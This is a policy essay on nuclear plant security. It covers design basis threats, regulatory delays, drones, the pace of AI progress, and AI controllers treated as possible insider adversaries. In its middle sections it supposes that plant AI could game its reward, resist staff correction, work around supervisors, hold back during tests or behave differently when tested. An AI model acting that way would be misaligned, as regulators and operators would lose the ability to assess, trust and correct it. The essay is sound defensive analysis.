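For sudden changes in the threat, the IAEA recommends a set of higher alert levels, each with extra measures that operators have agreed in advance. The NRC has had such a scheme, the Threat Advisory and Protective Measures System, since 2002. In the invented country, a higher level might require the reactor's operator to double its patrols and keep boats away from its riverbank. Staff could do both within hours because they would already have their instructions.

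Raising the alert level works best when a familiar danger increases. Doubling patrols might help if a militia attacked with twelve people instead of nine, but it would do nothing about a new kind of malicious software. Higher alert levels also suit temporary dangers, because guards cannot work overtime for years. Once a new tool has spread among attackers, the danger seldom passes, so the operator needs to change its protection permanently.

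### The delay after September 2001

A permanent change takes time because officials have to notice that attackers have a new ability and decide what plants must do about it, and then operators have to rebuild their protection. The dates after the attacks of September 2001 show roughly how long each step took.

| Date | Event | Full months since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2002 | NRC orders interim security measures | 5 |
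| 29 April 2003 | NRC orders plants to meet a stronger DBT | 19 |
| 29 April 2004 | Operators' new security plans due | 31 |
| 29 October 2004 | New plans must be in operation | 37 |
| 1 November 2005 | NRC has held mock attacks at 20 of 65 sites | 49 |
| 18 April 2007 | New DBT regulation takes effect | 67 |

Officials recognised the new threat only on the day of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Some of the hijackers had begun taking flying lessons in Florida in the summer of 2000, so the group had by then been building its ability for more than a year.

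The NRC took 19 months after the September 11 attacks to decide on a revised threat, even though it had tried to save time by consulting the industry while its analysts were still working. Upgrading security to meet the revised threat took another 18 months. *All Operating Power Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)* (2003) gave operators a year to write their plans and six more months to carry them out. Operators met the final deadline, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear plants meet deadline for security improvements* (2004), though there were concerns about the NRC's ability to review so many new plans. The industry put the cost of its security improvements since the attacks at more than $1.2 billion.

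The 2003 orders already bound the plants, so the 2007 regulation should not count as a further delay in protection. The regulation also met the deadline set by Congress, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) had calculated as May 2007. Plants had begun interim measures in early 2002, while they waited for the new DBT. Still, they did not have to be ready for the new adversary until three years after the attacks, and the NRC expected to need until 2007 to test them all.

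When the commissioners approved the 2003 DBT, they said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", without major changes to the security rules. This was reasonable, because an operator halfway through building one barrier cannot make good use of an order to build a different one, but it meant that the next revision would have to wait.

Rulemaking is not much faster today. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (February 2026) listed 25 August 2025 as the start of work on the 2026 proposed rule and 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. The agency missed that date. If it meets its new target of 12 January 2027, the rule will have taken nearly 17 months, even under a presidential order to hurry. Changing the secret details of the DBT should be quicker because it doesn't require a new regulation, but the April 2003 change was slow even though it didn't require one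 either.

### Small drones

No single attack forced the NRC to consider drones. Its staff used a five-step procedure, which the NRC's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”* describes:

1. Staff routinely read intelligence reports.
2. They study a possible new threat in depth and report to the commissioners.
3. They ask other government agencies for information.
4. They analyse how attackers could use the new ability against American nuclear facilities.
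5. If the commissioners agree, staff collect the views of industry and others, and the commissioners decide whether to add the ability to the DBT.

The NRC staff told the commissioners in 2017 that they would evaluate drones. They finished the second step of the evaluation that November and the third in September 2018. For the fourth, they commissioned an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories. They then ended the evaluation and made no changes, having concluded that plants had no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" that drones could exploit to cause radiological sabotage or theft. The Arms Control Association's *NRC Will Not Require Drone Defenses* dates the announcement to 30 October 2019.

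Officials do not need to revise a DBT for a new tool that only gives attackers something the DBT already includes. A drone with a camera can show attackers where the guards stand and which doors they use, but the DBT already assumes that attackers may have an insider who can tell them that. The same argument covers some uses of AI, such as working out a plant's layout from public documents.

The rest of the NRC's reasoning is weaker. It left drones out of the DBT because existing plants could withstand them, which resembles the circular argument the IAEA warns against. The NRC could answer that the protection comes mostly from the buildings, which safety rules require anyway. Its fact sheet *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) points out that plants are built to survive hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. An operator could not remove a reactor building to save money, as it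 might a truck barrier. But a new reactor may have different buildings, and thick walls do not protect guards outside them.

The conclusion also rested on an analysis of commercially available drones (NRC, 2020), which have improved a great deal since. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019) that plants would be unprepared for a rapidly evolving technology. In his NRC slides, *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Tony Bowers replies in effect that the agency continually reassesses the plants as drones improve. Because the analyses are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the NRC has repeated the full study.

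Since 2024, operators have had to report drones that fly over their plants, which should help officials notice a change in the threat sooner. But as of January 2025, guards had no authority to shoot the drones down.

### How far AI models improve between reviews

AI models are improving faster than drones did, which took years to go from filming nuclear plants to damaging them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the 50 per cent time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on the same tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

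Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth over *t* months is then

2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>

which comes to about 10-fold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. Officials who followed the IAEA's suggested cycle would therefore find, at each review, models that could complete tasks 10 to 32 times as long as those at the review before. Over the 19 months that the NRC took to decide on its 2003 DBT, the growth would be nearly 39-fold.

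These figures measure the length of software tasks, not the ability to attack. A model that can do a 20-hour programming job is not ten times as dangerous to a reactor as one that can do a two-hour job. Breaking into a network might require only a short task, in which case the ability to do longer ones would add little to the threat. Or it might require a long task that no model could complete until recently.

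A test in which a model tries to break into a network would address the question more directly. A single new result could also make a yearly review out of date. Suppose officials in the invented country finish a review in March, when no model can take over a well-secured company network by itself, and a model does so in April. The next review is eleven months away unless somebody asks for an earlier one. The April result still would not show that the model could interfere with a reactor's controls or get around its safety systems.

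### Which delay could be shorter

Officials can probably notice changes in AI sooner than they do now. In 2025, Lackner, a former IAEA nuclear security officer, and Kara, an AI safety researcher, ran meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, funded by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), they concluded that a "static, checklist approach" could not keep up with such rapid change. They recommended regular, informal meetings where both sides could share sensitive information, since few people know both fields.

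Such meetings would be cheap and could give regulators some warning, because developers see what a model can do before they release it, and attackers may have to wait longer still for a version whose safeguards they can remove. But Kinniment and colleagues also report that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure, so developers may notice some changes late.

Earlier notice would not make the decision or the rebuilding any faster. Software changes can be slow too, because operators have to check that they do not interfere with safety, and some must wait until the reactor next shuts down for refuelling. American operators had until the end of 2017 to complete the computer security programmes required by the 2009 rule. At the present rate, the time horizons of AI models would double more than 25 times in eight years. Nobody can know whether the trend will last that long, but an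 eight-year programme cannot be a response to any particular model.

### Setting a generous margin at the start

Officials would not have to respond to every improvement in attackers' capabilities if they had planned for stronger attackers from the start. The IAEA says that a state may design protection for a new facility against stronger attackers than its current threat assessment describes, because upgrading protection costs more once the plant is running.

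Truck bombs show how well this can work. The largest used in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT, according to GAO. Attackers might build a bigger one, but they would have to obtain the explosives and fit them into a vehicle. A margin is also fairly cheap, because the distance at which a blast falls to a given peak pressure grows only with the cube root of the charge:

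*d*<sub>2</sub> / *d*<sub>1</sub> = (*W*<sub>2</sub> / *W*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

Here *d* is the distance and *W* the weight of explosive. If a barrier 100 metres from the plant is enough for one bomb, a bomb twice as large would produce the same peak pressure at the plant from about 126 metres, and a bomb ten times as large from about 215 metres. Engineers would add more distance, since a larger blast also lasts longer. An operator with enough land could place the barrier far enough away that it would probably protect the plant for its whole life.

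The main obstacle to such margins is political, because they cost money now to stop attackers who may never exist. In 2003 the NRC's commissioners left two weapons out of the design basis threat that their own analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. The presidential order behind the NRC's 2026 proposed rule requires the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks", which leaves less room to plan for hypothetical ones.

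For AI, officials would not know how large a margin to choose even if they had the money. The rate of improvement has itself changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's measure at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110. Small differences in that number become large ones by the next review:

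| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| 135 days | 7-fold | 17-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 32-fold |

An official who relied on the historical rate would have allowed for less than a fifth of the growth that the present rate produces in 18 months. Better information may not be available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development at one leading company, which is what a forecaster would most want to know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

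Computer skill also has no equivalent of the cube-root rule, so an engineer who knew exactly how long a task AI models could complete in 2040 would still not know how much stronger to make a plant's network.

The growth may slow, which would make a margin easier to set, but the designers of a reactor that may run for 60 years would have to guess when. If the growth does not slow soon, even a thousandfold margin will last only about three years.

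## Treating an AI system in the plant's control as a possible adversary

Attackers can bring an AI model to a reactor, but the plant's operator may also install one and give it some of the work that control-room staff do now. Officials would then have to decide whether the DBT should cover a system the plant depends on.

### What AI does in nuclear plants

Most AI in nuclear plants advises people and does not control equipment. According to the IAEA's *Considerations for deploying artificial intelligence applications in the nuclear power industry* (2025), most proposed uses were still in pilot phases. Models search maintenance records, monitor sensor readings for early signs of a fault, and flag suspicious places in ultrasonic scans for inspectors. One model already in use predicts how much moisture the steam in a boiling-water reactor will carry towards the turbine, which helps engineers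 plan the next load of fuel.

To describe how far a plant relies on AI, the IAEA uses a scale from the NRC:

| Level | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 | People, with help from AI |
| 2 | People, with AI adding to their own judgement |
| 3 | The machine, under human supervision |
| 4 | The machine, with no human intervention |

The uses above belong at Level 1 or 2, but an experiment in 2026 probably reached Level 3. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a team in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. An ordinary automatic loop first calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod. The team then added a reinforcement-learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and error which actions score best. The system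 evened out small changes in power without anyone at the reactor moving the rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could still override the system.

Plans for new reactors are more ambitious, but the people behind them describe the AI's role differently. Prometheus is a US Department of Energy project that uses AI to design, license, build and run reactors faster. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* quotes John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, telling Congress in January 2026 that the project would demonstrate a reactor "operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". Argonne National Laboratory, a partner in the project, expects AI agents to manage routine plant tasks and alert human operators when a decision is complex, and hopes to halve the number of operating staff. Idaho National Laboratory's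 project page, *Prometheus*, uses "autonomous operations" to mean that AI monitors the plant and recommends actions under human oversight.

These descriptions range from about Level 2 to nearly Level 4. The difference matters for security, because a system that recommends closing a valve still needs a person to close it.

In May 2026 the NRC published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposal for very small reactors that would let applicants include features for off-site or autonomous operation and adjust staffing to match. One licensed operator might then oversee a whole fleet. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other matters, by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

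A separate rule for new reactors, Part 53, is already final. The law firm K&L Gates notes that it lets a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules do not allow. Neither rule requires the automatic system to be an AI.

### What regulators have said about it

In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded that they could generally accommodate AI, with some gaps in the guidance. The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, found possible gaps in 71 guides. It also found that most of the regulations require somebody or something to complete an action, without specifying that a human must do it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The institute thought it unclear whether an AI system should have a switch for handing control back to people.

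Regulators from several countries, plant operators and AI developers have also worked through a hypothetical case in which a model looked for anomalies in live plant data. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that being able to explain a model's output was not enough where safety was at stake, and that plants would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. They also wanted agreed standards for verifying AI, which do not yet exist.

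The IAEA left the safety and security of AI out of its 2025 publication and promised a separate one on those subjects. In April 2025 it approved a research project on protecting nuclear AI from tampering, which it describes in *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*. It also scheduled a *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* for the week ending 4 December 2026 and invited talks on autonomous operation and on the security of AI systems.

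### Tool, target or adversary

Most writing on AI and nuclear security concerns people who use AI to attack a plant. Lackner and Kara divide such an attack into target selection, planning and execution. The experts they consulted expected AI to help mainly with the first two, for example by combining thousands of public documents to find a weak site. At the most dangerous plants, attackers would probably still have to get inside. An ordinary DBT can accommodate this threat, though officials may have to raise some of its values. Lackner and Kara deliberately left out AI that operators build into their plants.

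*Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical reactor run by software instead of human operators. The software reads the sensors, predicts what the plant will do, picks a strategy and sends the commands. The paper assesses the danger that a human attacker could corrupt the software's data or algorithms so that it gives a harmful command. The AI is the target, and the adversary is still a person with a goal, a budget and a set of skills.

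An AI system could also act against the plant without any human attacker. Developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn something other than what they wanted. For example, a controller rewarded for keeping a power reading steady might learn to manipulate the reading instead of controlling the power. A more capable system, with a wider range of possible actions, might learn to avoid anything that lowers its reward, including correction by staff.

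Engineers would call the first of these a fault, and safety analysis already deals with faults. The second starts to look like an adversary, because the harmful actions depend on what the defenders do. An insider might wait to sabotage a pump until its backup is under repair, and so might a system that had learned to work around its supervisors.

The facts about present and planned uses come from the laboratories and regulators. The idea that a plant's own AI could be the adversary is an inference, and nuclear security guidance does not require anyone to act on it. The IAEA's definition of an insider covers only people. But the IAEA is concerned about insiders because they can use their access, authority and knowledge against the plant, and that reason does not depend on their being human.

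### Which attributes still have a maximum

The IAEA chose the attributes in a DBT with people in mind, so applying them to an AI system is also an inference. Some apply much better than others.

The **number** of adversaries is easy to state, because the operator knows how many copies of a controller it has installed, but the figure is nearly useless. The number of gunmen matters because each can be in only one place, but a single copy of a controller could command every pump and valve it is connected to.

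**Skill** depends on the kind of system. Officials can describe the worst that a model trained only to move one control rod could do. A general-purpose model, such as one that writes software and answers questions, has no such obvious limit. Its developer can report what it has done so far, but this shows only the minimum it is capable of.

Officials can set a maximum for the system's **knowledge** only by assuming the worst. An operator can list the drawings and data it has given the system, but often cannot list what the system learned earlier. The IAEA points out that companies generally adapt large language models trained by others, which makes the training data less visible. The experts Lackner and Kara consulted also thought a model might fill in the blanks in a censored document. A cautious official would therefore set the limit at "complete knowledge of the plant", which nothing can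 exceed.

**Access** has the firmest upper limit, because a controller acts on the plant through cables that engineers can trace. At PUR1 the system moved one auxiliary rod, so the worst it could do directly was move that rod through its full travel at full speed. The *reach* of a person or system is the set of physical actions they can cause in the plant, whatever their skill. An engineer can work out a controller's reach from drawings and equipment tests without knowing how the controller makes decisions.

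An AI system's reach is a dependable limit only if the plant's connections continue to match the drawings. If a controller shares a network with other equipment, a system skilled enough to find a flaw in the network could extend its reach, so an assessment that sets no limit on the system's skill can't assume a limit on its access. A technician can also extend the system's reach unintentionally by adding a connection for convenience that nobody records in the drawings.

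**Authority** is formally limited by the operator, who decides which of the system's commands take effect without human approval. In practice the system's authority may be much greater, because a system that only gives advice has almost as much authority as a controller if the staff always follow it. For example, if an inspection model marks 2 per cent of a scan as suspicious and a tired inspector looks only at that 2 per cent, the other 98 per cent in effect passes inspection on the model's output alone.

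**Persistence** can extend for as long as the AI system is installed. Software does not get tired, and the risk of being identified would not deter it the way it might deter a non-violent human insider. An operator can shorten the system's persistence by erasing its memory between tasks, but any behavior it learned in training would remain.

**Motive** is the adversary attribute that fits an AI system worst. Debt, ideology and revenge do not apply. Whatever the system's training rewarded takes their place, and no one can reliably determine what that was by examining the finished model. If officials ruled the system out as an adversary for lack of a motive, their only basis would be that they had not found one.

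The rule that an adversary's attributes must form a credible combination is less useful for an AI system than for people, who tend to be weaker in some attributes when they are stronger in others. A general-purpose system given a controller's job could combine complete knowledge, unlimited patience and high skill, and no one would have needed to recruit it.

### Four ways the limit can fail

If officials nevertheless write down a limit on an AI system's ability, the limit could be wrong because nobody has measured that ability. Spirito and colleagues mostly assume a vendor who supplies full details of how the system works, but they mention another who delivers it as a black box. Even an open vendor may have tested only whether the system runs the plant well, and not whether it could mislead the staff. The blank in that row of the table means "unknown", as it did for the militia's funding.

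A correct limit can also go out of date when the vendor updates the system. In Spirito and colleagues' example, the vendor sends new strategies and knowledge every quarter. If officials reviewed the DBT every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA suggests, the system would change four to six times between reviews. Human insiders also change, but they do not gain a new set of skills over a weekend. In a joint paper quoted by MeriTalk, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

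Copies cause a different problem. Protection against insiders relies heavily on two people being unlikely to go wrong together, and two copies of one model may go wrong together every time. Safety engineers have a simple formula for equipment that shares a weakness. If each of two controllers has a chance *p* of giving a harmful command in a year, and a fraction β of those failures affects both at once, the chance that both fail is approximately

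β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

If *p* is 1 in 100, two fully independent controllers (β = 0) would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing in the same year. If a tenth of the failures were shared, the chance would be about 1 in 900. For identical copies that receive the same readings, β might be close to 1, and the second controller would add almost nothing. These values are invented, but the effect is familiar from pumps and valves.

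A DBT describes an attack on one plant, but copies of the same AI controller could run in several. If one person oversees ten small reactors and each has a copy, a flaw that appears in one could appear in all ten within hours.

The hardest failure to deal with is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. In 2015 American regulators announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model that could tell tests from normal running might learn to treat them differently without anyone programming it to, if that improved its score. Officials testing such a model would measure only the limit of what it did under test.

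### Capability tests as the threat assessment

Officials assess the threat from human adversaries using informants, police files and past attacks. None of these exists for a new AI model, so the natural substitute is to test it. Officials could put a copy in a simulated plant, give it the access it would have in the real one, and see what it can do.

Such tests are good at showing that a system *can* do something. If the copy gets past a barrier between two networks even once, officials can add that ability to the DBT without a theory about its motives. They also avoid a long wait for an attack somewhere in the world to show that such an attack is possible, as happened with truck bombs.

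A test in which the system fails is harder to interpret. It shows that the system cannot do the thing only if several further statements are true:

- The testers gave it the tools, time and instructions that it would need.
- It did as well as it was able to.
- The simulated plant resembled the real one where it mattered.
- The operator then installed the same version, with the same connections.

The testers can check the last of these fairly easily and the first with some effort. The second is difficult to check, and more tests do not settle it, because a system that held back once could hold back again.

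Even if the system is doing its best, it takes a lot of testing to show that harmful commands are rare. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no harmful command, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1 in 100, and a controller that makes one decision a second would then give hundreds of harmful commands a day. To show with the same confidence that harmful commands come less than once in ten years on average, the testers would need about thirty years of faultless running, real or simulated.

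Thirty years of testing is more feasible than it sounds, because many simulated copies can run at once and faster than real time. The resulting evidence may be useful for a narrow controller, but it covers only chance failures in conditions like those simulated. The IAEA warns that models perform worse the further they get from their training data, and that the largest ones may react in very unexpected ways to strange or hostile input. A serious accident is strange input by definition, and plants have had too few of them to supply much data. The calculation also assumes that harmful commands arrive at random. If the system behaves differently when it is being tested, the rate of harmful commands in testing does not predict the rate in the plant.

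Regulators partly recognize this difficulty. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise, they asked for quantifiable justifications that an auditor could check, and the IAEA accepts that engineers can validate complex models only by their performance and other indirect means. Both were concerned with mistakes, however, and the indirect means would be even less reliable against an adversary.

Capability tests can therefore provide half of the threat assessment, a minimum for the AI system's assumed ability, which should be raised whenever the system does something new. They cannot establish the maximum, which the design of the plant depends on.

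Staff could also watch the system while it works instead of relying on its earlier behavior. But the IAEA notes that deep-learning models are so complex that their internal logic is hard to monitor directly.

### Whether the state could step in

The state probably could not serve as the backstop against an AI system that is already in the control loop. Guards and police take minutes to arrive, but a command to close a valve takes effect in seconds, triggers no perimeter alarm, and may look like routine operation. Nobody would know whom to call, and soldiers could do little beyond helping to repair the damage.

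The state also loses its main advantage, which is warning. Any signs that an AI system is dangerous are more likely to be in its developer's test results than anywhere an intelligence service would normally look. A government could demand those results and refuse to license a design it did not trust. Both measures are useful, but they happen before the system is switched on, so they are more like approving a reactor design than sending in the police.

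After a harmful command from the AI system, a crew with a portable pump might still prevent fuel damage. If the plant has no staff on site, the crew would have to come from elsewhere. That is a reason to find out how long the fuel can go without cooling before deciding to run the plant without on-site staff.

American law seems to support the same conclusion, although no court has considered the question. A controller that the operator chose, bought and connected does not fit the 1967 rule's phrase "enemies of the United States" well. It is closer to the operator's own failings, which the judges in Siegel's case expected the operator to guard against. If that reading is right, the whole threat falls within the design basis, and the operator is responsible for guarding against it.

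### Is the worry overstated?

There is a good case against treating plant AI as a possible adversary. Nobody has reported an AI system acting against a nuclear plant as an adversary would. Most plant AI cannot take actions at all, and the models that detect cracks or predict moisture lack the general understanding of the world needed to form a plan. A program that moves one rod is not the kind of thing that can have a motive. If it fails, it fails like other control equipment, and reactors have always had separate safety systems for such failures.

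The reactors that might run without staff are also meant to be the ones that could do the least damage. According to Power Magazine, the microreactor proposal would let the NRC focus on the worst hypothetical accident instead of analysing many lesser ones. If even that accident would release very little radioactive material, it does not matter who or what causes it.

No test establishes the most harm that a disgruntled licensed operator could do on a night shift either, but plants still employ human operators. AI might make plants safer overall. The IAEA expects it to catch faults earlier and reduce human error, and a plant with fewer employees has fewer possible human insiders. An official who kept AI out because of a threat that has never occurred would certainly give up those benefits.

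These arguments are convincing for the systems that plants use in 2026, and ignoring those systems' possible hostility would weaken a DBT very little. The arguments are weaker for the agents that Prometheus is planning. An agent that manages routine tasks across a plant needs broad knowledge and many connections, and would probably be built on a general-purpose model. The clean record is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any AI system has yet had the authority to do harm. Human operators differ from AI agents in that regulators have decades of experience of how they go wrong, and no two of them are copies of each other.

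The point about connections holds up best. A controller can affect only the equipment it is connected to, and separate safety equipment can overrule it, as at PUR1. But these limits depend on how engineers built a particular plant, and they could build the next one differently. Chris Ritter, who directs AI work at Idaho National Laboratory, was careful to say that the safety controls could overrule the controller "in this experiment".

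For now, people tampering with the controller is a more likely danger than the controller learning something harmful by itself, but it would send the same commands over the same cables in either case. An engineer can therefore decide which valves it may move, how far and how fast, without settling which danger is more probable.

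## Designing protection without a limit on the attacker's ability

American regulators and laboratories have developed design methods that start from what a controller can reach rather than how skilled it is. They had human hackers in mind, but the methods also apply to an AI system.

### The change of question

Suppose a DBT contains a list of adversaries, *A*. Each adversary *a* could carry out certain sequences of actions at the plant, which together form the set *C*(*a*). Let *H*(*s*) be the harm that follows from a sequence *s*, such as the radiation dose at the site boundary, and let *L* be the most harm that the regulator will accept. A DBT requires that

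*H*(*s*) ≤ *L* for every *s* in *C*(*a*), for every *a* in *A*

Real protection achieves this only with some probability, such as the 0.855 in the worked case of the river attack.

The alternative starts from the control system's reach, *R*. Here *R* has to include every sequence of physical actions that the system can cause, in any order and with any timing. The requirement becomes

*H*(*s*) ≤ *L* for every *s* in *R*

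The requirement does not depend on who the adversary is, because any sequence that a hacker, a dishonest vendor or an AI model produces through the control system is in *R*. A plant that meets the requirement therefore withstands any attack made through the control system, including those that officials have never thought of. Engineers have to know *R* and be able to calculate *H*, but nobody has to estimate an attacker's skill, patience or motive.

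This requirement is stricter than a DBT, because *R* contains sequences that no known attacker would use. If a sequence would cause too much harm, engineers can shrink *R*, for example by removing a connection or fitting a one-way data link, or change the plant so that the sequence does less damage. If they can do neither, they have to argue that attackers could not find the sequence or access the controls, and that argument again depends on the attackers' ability.

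The requirement also covers only harm done through the control system. Nine gunmen can do harm directly, and how much depends on what they can carry and how long the guards delay them, so a plant would still need a DBT for them. The test for achievable target sets in the 2026 proposed rule only partly removes the limit on the attacker's ability, since it is based on the dose but still uses the attackers defined in the DBT.

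### Heat that leaves without equipment

The clearest case of a plant that could meet the stricter requirement is a very small reactor that has lost all its cooling equipment. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximate formula in 1948 for the heat that fuel produces after shutdown:

*P*/*P*<sub>0</sub> = 0.0622 × [*t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the reactor's full heat output, *T* is how long it ran at full power and *t* is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. After a year at power, *T* is about 31.5 million. One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600. The two terms in the bracket are then 0.194 and 0.032, and the result is about 0.0101, or 1 per cent.

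| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,000 MW reactor | 10 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 0.10 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 0.044 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 0.024 MW |

The percentages are the same for both reactors, but the large one has 300 times as much heat to lose. Over the first day, its fuel would heat and boil away about 600 tonnes of cold water, compared with 2 tonnes for the small one.

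Without water or pumps, the heat has to escape through the reactor vessel. A dull steel surface at 300 °C radiates roughly 4.5 kilowatts per square metre to surroundings at 30 °C. A vessel 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres tall has about 33 square metres of surface, so it would radiate 150 kilowatts, more than the 10 MW reactor produces an hour after shutdown. A large reactor's vessel might have 250 square metres and would radiate about 1.1 MW, less than a twentieth of the 30 MW it needs to lose. To radiate that much, the steel would have to reach about 1,000 °C, at which it has lost most of its strength, and the fuel inside would be hotter still.

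The difference comes from geometry. As a reactor gets bigger, the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that loses it, and heat from the middle of the core has farther to travel. The heat is greater in the first hour, so the core and vessel must absorb some of it. The fuel must also tolerate the resulting temperature, and the space around the vessel must stay cool. A real design would need much more analysis. No command can change the area of a vessel or the rate at which atoms decay. If an AI system switched off every pump at the small reactor, the most it could do to the cooling, the fuel could still survive.

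All of this assumes that the chain reaction has stopped. If the controller kept it running at full power, the reactor would produce a hundred times as much heat as the fuel does an hour after shutdown. A designer therefore also has to show that the reactor will shut down whatever the controller does, for example because its chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, or because separate rods fall into the core.

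### The cyber rule for new reactors

American regulation already contains something close to this approach. The NRC published the final version of Part 53, its new rules for licensing reactors, on 30 March 2026. An operator licensed under Part 53 may choose section 73.110 for its computer security. According to eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the operator must then protect against cyber-attacks that could impair either the digital functions that keep a release below the dose limits for design basis accidents or those that physical security depends on.

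The rule still refers to the DBT. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Discussion of Part 73 Cyber Security* (2021), an early draft, presented the approach as "in lieu of" protecting plants against attacks up to the DBT. The final text restores the phrase "up to and including the design-basis threat". An operator could therefore argue that its programme does not have to stop attackers stronger than the DBT.

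The recommended analysis begins without any such limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the guide to the rule, sets out three levels, and operators stop as soon as they can show that no cyber-attack could cause either consequence:

1. **Facility level.** Engineers assume that the attack on the plant's computers succeeds, and ask whether the plant's physical design and existing protection would prevent the consequences anyway.
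2. **Function level.** For any scenario that remains, they look for ways to deny access to the controls through doors, wires, radio links and portable devices. The new measures have to work without action by staff or by a digital system.
3. **System level.** Where access is still possible, they work out detailed attack steps and add ways to prevent, detect and respond to them.

An operator that succeeds at the facility level needs only a small programme, mainly staff training, risk management, record-keeping and checks on changes to equipment. The operator should also have evidence from modelling or tests, which could include the calculation for the 10 MW reactor.

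At the system level, the approach again assumes a limit on the attacker's ability. The guide recommends covering credible attacks derived from those already made public, possibly using the ATT&CK catalogue. This has the same weakness as Benjamin's sample DBT, since a new technique would not be on the list. The approach therefore avoids assumptions about attackers only for the scenarios that engineers can close off earlier.

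The guide's example shows how hard it can be to close them off. An attacker changes the steam temperature reading in a gas-cooled reactor so that it looks too low. The controller's program, working correctly, responds by speeding up the machine that circulates the helium coolant. The faster flow cools the fuel, which strengthens the chain reaction and raises the reactor's power, although nobody has asked for more.

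The recommended remedy is to limit how quickly the circulator can change speed. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges, this slows the rise in power without preventing it, giving an operator time to intervene or another system time to act. Relying on another system is safer, provided that it takes its own measurements. More time would not have helped the staff at Natanz, because their displays looked normal throughout the attack.

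The guide also doesn't require operators to combine a cyber-attack with physical tampering or explosives in this analysis. Suppose the militia blew up the structure that lets a small reactor cool itself while somebody else used a cyber-attack to hold its control rods out. Each attack might be harmless alone, and neither the facility-level cyber analysis nor a mock assault would necessarily test them together.

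### An attacker who controls every computer

Sandia National Laboratories has developed the three levels into a method called tiered cybersecurity analysis. In the first tier, engineers assume that the attacker already controls every digital system, component and network in the plant and is limited only by what the plant can physically do. *Cybersecurity Consequence Prioritized Design via Simulation* (2024) describes this attacker as "omnipotent, omniscient, and all powerful in the digital domain". An AI system with complete knowledge of the plant and unlimited skill would be no stronger than this attacker, so engineers would not have to change the first tier to account for it.

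Designers who set no limit on the attacker's ability would have to change some of the safety analysis they rely on. A safety engineer may rule out an accident because it needs two valves to fail in the same minute, which might happen by chance once in a million years. An attacker who controls both valves can make them fail together. Sandia's analysts therefore check whether an attacker could create conditions that safety engineers had dismissed as too unlikely.

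*An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control* (Maccarone, James and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a hypothetical microreactor in which motors turn drums beside the core to raise or lower the power. The paper recommends a voltage regulator to limit the motors' speed and physical stops to limit how far the drums can turn in each mode of operation. It also suggests separate motors for the two directions, so that a slow motor raises the power and a faster one can still reduce it quickly.

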